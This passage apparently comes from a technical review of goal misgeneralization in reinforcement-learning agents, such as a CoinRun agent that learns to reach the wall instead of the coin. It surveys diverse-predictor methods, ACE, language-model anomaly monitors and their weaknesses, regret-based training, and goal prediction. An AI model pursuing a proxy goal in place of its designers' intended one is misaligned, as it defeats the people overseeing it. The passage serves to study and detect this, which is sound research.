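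They prove that this works in a simple case where two features always match in training and $h_1$ uses only one of them. The best $h_2$ then uses only the other feature, as long as the new examples include combinations of the features that were absent from training.

In one test of D-BAT, colour and shape both identified handwritten digits during training. On digits with random colours, an ordinary network was 12.3% accurate and the better of two D-BAT predictors was 90.2% accurate. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis and an ordinary ensemble of two on bird photographs in which waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, the ensemble was 34.8% accurate and DivDis was 82.4% accurate. Using labels to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so both members had probably relied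 on the background.

With four labelled examples, DivDis did better on these photographs and a set of celebrity faces than two other methods did with 128. But its results were mixed when the background or other misleading feature was only partly reliable in training. On the ordinary version of the celebrity benchmark, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. An older method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it for the worst group and 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

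Pagliardini and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between models can reveal unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles of four models on small photographs from five categories, then tested them on images from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles and dropout often gave their top label a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Unlike the other methods, the D-BAT ensembles had the advantage of being trained to disagree on unlabelled images from five further categories.

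### A coin predictor and a wall predictor

In CoinRun, the same approach could train reward predictors. On ordinary levels, a predictor that follows the coin and one that follows the wall would both fit the rewards perfectly.

Suppose the first predictor uses the wall to predict reward. In one screen from a level where the coin has been moved, the agent stands at the wall, with no coin there, and this predictor gives a probability of 0.95 that the agent has earned the reward. Under D-BAT, a second predictor that also used the wall would receive a penalty of 2.35, while one that used the coin would receive 0.10. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes the second predictor towards using the coin, even though the screen has no label.

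| Moment in a moved-coin level | Coin predictor | Wall predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs underneath a coin on a ledge | No reward | No reward |
| Agent touches the coin | Reward | No reward |
| Agent reaches the bare wall | No reward | Reward |

The predictors predict different rewards for reaching the wall, but the same reward as the agent runs underneath the coin, where the goals first diverge. An alarm that compared only their reward predictions would sound too late. Designers could get an earlier warning by training one policy for each predicted reward and comparing the policies' actions. Under the ledge, the coin policy would jump, while the wall policy would keep running.

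As in an ordinary ensemble, the policies could also disagree at harmless forks. Designers could ignore disagreements where the coin predictor estimates that the wall policy's action would lose little reward. However, the threshold would have to be low. With a discount of 0.999 per step, running one step past the coin delays the reward by two steps, which reduces a reward of 10 by about 0.02. If the agent were about to drop off a cliff it could not climb back up, the predicted loss would be nearly the whole reward.

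### Irrelevant disagreements and missing goals

D-BAT encourages disagreement on every unlabelled example, including those where the goals agree. If the moved-coin levels also had a new background, a second predictor could follow the wall rule on old backgrounds and reverse it on new ones. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first predictor on every new screen without learning anything about coins. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises when telling old data from new is easier than learning a different feature.

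DivDis would penalise a complete reversal, but not necessarily a partial one. If half of the new levels had a green background, a head that reversed the wall rule only on those levels could be statistically independent of the wall head. If about 1% of screens should earn a reward, the regularisation term might still penalise this head, because it would predict a reward on about half of them.

The choice of unlabelled examples therefore matters greatly. In another D-BAT test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half identified the label in training. When the digit stopped being informative, accuracy was 73.3% if the unlabelled examples also showed cars and trucks, and 58.0% if they showed other objects. Guessing would give 50%.

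Another problem is that every predictor may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. Two CoinRun heads, for example, might learn "move right" and "reach the wall". *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) criticises both methods for learning only two models, since its test images contain four features that predict the label. Both methods can train more, and Lee and colleagues used 20 heads on a simple problem, but designers rarely know how many they need.

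Teney and colleagues train each of their models to respond to different changes in the input. They also restrict the models to changes that occur in natural images, since the models could otherwise differ only in how they respond to meaningless noise. This method finds more candidates, but someone still has to choose among them using information from outside the training data.

### ACE and model splintering

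Stuart Armstrong described a similar problem in 2020 as *model splintering*, in which conditions change so much that previously valid concepts stop being valid. In CoinRun, moving the coin splits the concept of success into touching the coin and reaching the end of the level, while changing the background leaves the concept intact.

Armstrong and colleagues later applied this idea to CoinRun with ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Their agent trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right. It received no rewards in these levels, but saved images from the first 50 timesteps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.

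A person could choose between the two reward functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each and picking the one that showed success. One such choice was enough to select the coin reward. The agent then trained for 100,000 timesteps on levels where the coin had been moved, using its own estimate of the coin reward. A "prudent" version received no human answer and maximised the average of the two reward functions.

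| Agent | Moved-coin levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error of each figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. The agents' behaviour in one level also supports the result. The standard agent kept jumping at the wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

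The prudent agent may have done worse partly because touching the coin ends a CoinRun level. An agent that values both goals can therefore do best by visiting the wall first and then returning to the coin, but the longer route gives it more chances to die or get stuck.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from how ACE finds the two reward functions. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues do not describe it. They also do not report how much results varied between training runs, how accurately the chosen function recognised coins, or why the agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. The standard agent had no additional training on the new levels. Training an agent there for the same 100,000 timesteps with the true reward would have shown how close ACE came to the best possible result.

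ACE corrects a goal after designers have collected levels from the new conditions, and the experiment did not test it as a detector. Running a policy for each reward function could make it one, but this would have the same difficulties as using a pair of DivDis or D-BAT predictors.

### Language models that check the scene

Designers who can describe the intended goal in words do not have to infer it from training data. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) use this approach in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* to detect what they call semantic anomalies, in which familiar objects appear in a misleading combination. For example, some Tesla cars reacted to inactive traffic lights on the back of a truck, or to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A coin on a ledge is a similar combination of familiar objects.

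The monitor uses an object detector twice a second to turn the camera image into a list of objects, such as "a traffic light on a truck". For each object, a language model then answers whether it is common, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The monitor raises an alarm if the model classifies the scene as abnormal.

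In a driving simulator, the language-model monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies and gave false alarms on 22% of normal observations. A Mahalanobis detector had a similar false-alarm rate, 21%, but detected only 48% of the anomalies. A detector based on the vision system's uncertainty detected 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With perfect scene descriptions, the language model detected every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%, so most of the monitor's errors came from the object detector.

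The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, a monitor that raised an alarm at random on 22% of observations would detect it about 92% of the time, since $1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 0.92$. The comparison with the Mahalanobis detector is better evidence, though that detector's alarms may have come in clusters, which would give it fewer chances to catch an anomaly.

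*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) instead defines the false-positive rate as the chance that a monitor sounds an alarm at any point in a successful run. By that standard, even a false-alarm rate of 8% per observation is high, because if the errors were independent, a monitor that checked twice a second would sound at least one alarm in 96% of normal 20-second drives.

The monitor also has no information about what the agent will do. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the scenes where this object resembled a block or bowl, and 16% of those where it did not. Among the scenes with lookalikes, the model flagged 113 of the 136 where the robot failed and 103 of the 114 where the robot succeeded. The flags matched human judgements of what might confuse a robot, but did not predict whether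 this robot would fail.

For CoinRun, designers could state in the prompt that the agent should get the coin. The monitor might then flag every coin on a ledge, even for an agent that had learned to fetch it. It could also miss a failure by assuming that the agent could get the coin. In one driving scene, the language model dismissed a stop sign on a billboard because it assumed the vehicle could recognise and obey stop signs. Adding that the agent may only have learned to reach the wall would help, but the designers would first have to guess the proxy goal.

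Other errors came from the wording. The monitor interpreted "a house on the sidewalk" as a house blocking the way, and reordering the objects in the description reversed its classification in two scenes. It also detected only 9% of the vision system's mistakes, compared with 80% for the uncertainty-based detector at a similar false-alarm rate.

Language models can also be too slow for real-time use. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide the work into two stages. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with stored embeddings of normal scenes. If nothing similar is stored, a larger model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous.

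On written scenarios for a flying taxi, GPT-4 made this decision with 90% accuracy when it reasoned step by step and 79% when it answered immediately. The small model took 0.028 seconds per scene, but GPT-4's reasoning took 18.88 seconds on average. An agent that makes 20 decisions a second would take about 378 actions before GPT-4 finished reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues handle the delay by keeping safe alternatives within reach. When the small model detects an anomaly, a drone slows down and stays where it can still get to its alternative landing sites until the larger model responds. In 500 simulated scenarios with response times of at most 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the site that the larger model selected. With an earlier planner that did not account for the delay, it did so in 23% of cases. A CoinRun agent could similarly wait under the ledge until the monitor had determined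 whether the coin mattered.

Later robotics work tries to avoid calling a large model for every problem. In *FrankenBot* (2025), a vision-language model writes small programs in advance to detect likely anomalies, such as a moved object. If these programs miss an anomaly, a small language model compares the scene with the task instruction, and the large model handles the most complex cases. A program that tracked the coin's position would detect a misplaced coin immediately, but the large model would first have to identify that possibility.

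*RC-NF* (2026) still reports delays of several seconds for monitors that rely on a vision-language model's reasoning. Its own detector reacts within 100 milliseconds. The detector learns how the robot and task-relevant objects normally move together, then flags unusual combinations. In CoinRun, designers would have to name the coin as a relevant object. The detector could then respond before the agent passed the coin, but it would probably also flag a coin directly in the agent's path.

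### Training on levels that separate the goals

If designers can obtain the correct reward in unusual levels, they may do better to change the training than to add an alarm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, which is how far it falls short of the best possible expected reward:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

*Minimax-regret* training adds an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret, and trains the policy to do as well as possible on those.

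Suppose the best policy always earns a reward of 1, and a wall-seeking policy does too, except on the 1% of levels where the coin is misplaced, where it earns nothing. Ordinary training might not correct the wall-seeking policy, because its average regret is only 0.01, but an adversary would choose only levels with misplaced coins, raising its regret to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward under any later mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

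Real adversaries are less thorough than an ideal one. One tested adversary stores levels with high estimated regret and reuses them for training, and another also makes small random edits to those levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when the two goals conflicted in 1% of levels, while ordinary training needed around 10%. The editing method could succeed even when no level began with a conflict, if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

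Estimating regret is difficult because the best possible reward is usually unknown. One practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average. This estimate would reveal a CoinRun agent's later failures to reach a misplaced coin only if the agent had once touched the coin by accident. Otherwise, the estimated regret would be zero, and the adversary would have no reason to keep the level. A similar problem probably explains why, in the gridworld with keys and chests, training with the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary used this estimate. When it used exact regret, the agent learned the intended goal at every nonzero share of conflicting levels tested.

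The designers must be able to generate levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal conflict, and to score them correctly, but they do not need to know the proxy goal or recognise these levels in advance. The guarantee does not cover changes that neither the designers nor the adversary can produce.

### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

Even when designers cannot generate every possible conflict, they might still predict which proxy an agent is likely to learn. Brown and Young found that maze agents choose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, and also tried to predict these choices from training history alone. They used the 108 agents whose preferences they had already analysed and another 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Each agent trained in one or two stages, with a single goal object in each stage.

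Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces an agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers, written $w$. An object with features $\phi$, such as "red" and "cross", has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn to value each feature and how training on one feature affects others. The method simulates training by adjusting $w$ until the model chooses the goal object often enough, then uses the resulting values to predict choices between other objects.

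Suppose training on a red cross gives it a value of 5, and the entries of $S$ are 2 for "cross", 1 for "red" and zero for any effect of one on the other. Starting from zero, the model divides the value in proportion to the squares, $2^2$ and $1^2$. A blue cross then has a value of 4, and a red ring has a value of 1. The odds of choosing one object over another are $e$ raised to the difference in their values, so the model predicts the agent will choose the blue cross about 20 times as often as the red ring.

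Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents. Their model predicted the agents' choices better than versions that used only the last stage of training or left out the effects of features on each other. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent has trained on.

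Agents often kept valuing features from their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for it and weakened its learning of the second goal's other feature. An agent's latest task therefore does not fully predict what it will pursue in new conditions.

Such a forecast could supply the candidate goal that an alarm lacks. If designers wanted an agent to pursue red objects but the model predicted that it would follow shape, the alarm could flag scenes where colour and shape point to different objects. But the model covers only the features its designers listed, and Brown and Young did not include position, which matters most in CoinRun. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, so their results do not show how often two agents with the same training would learn different goals.
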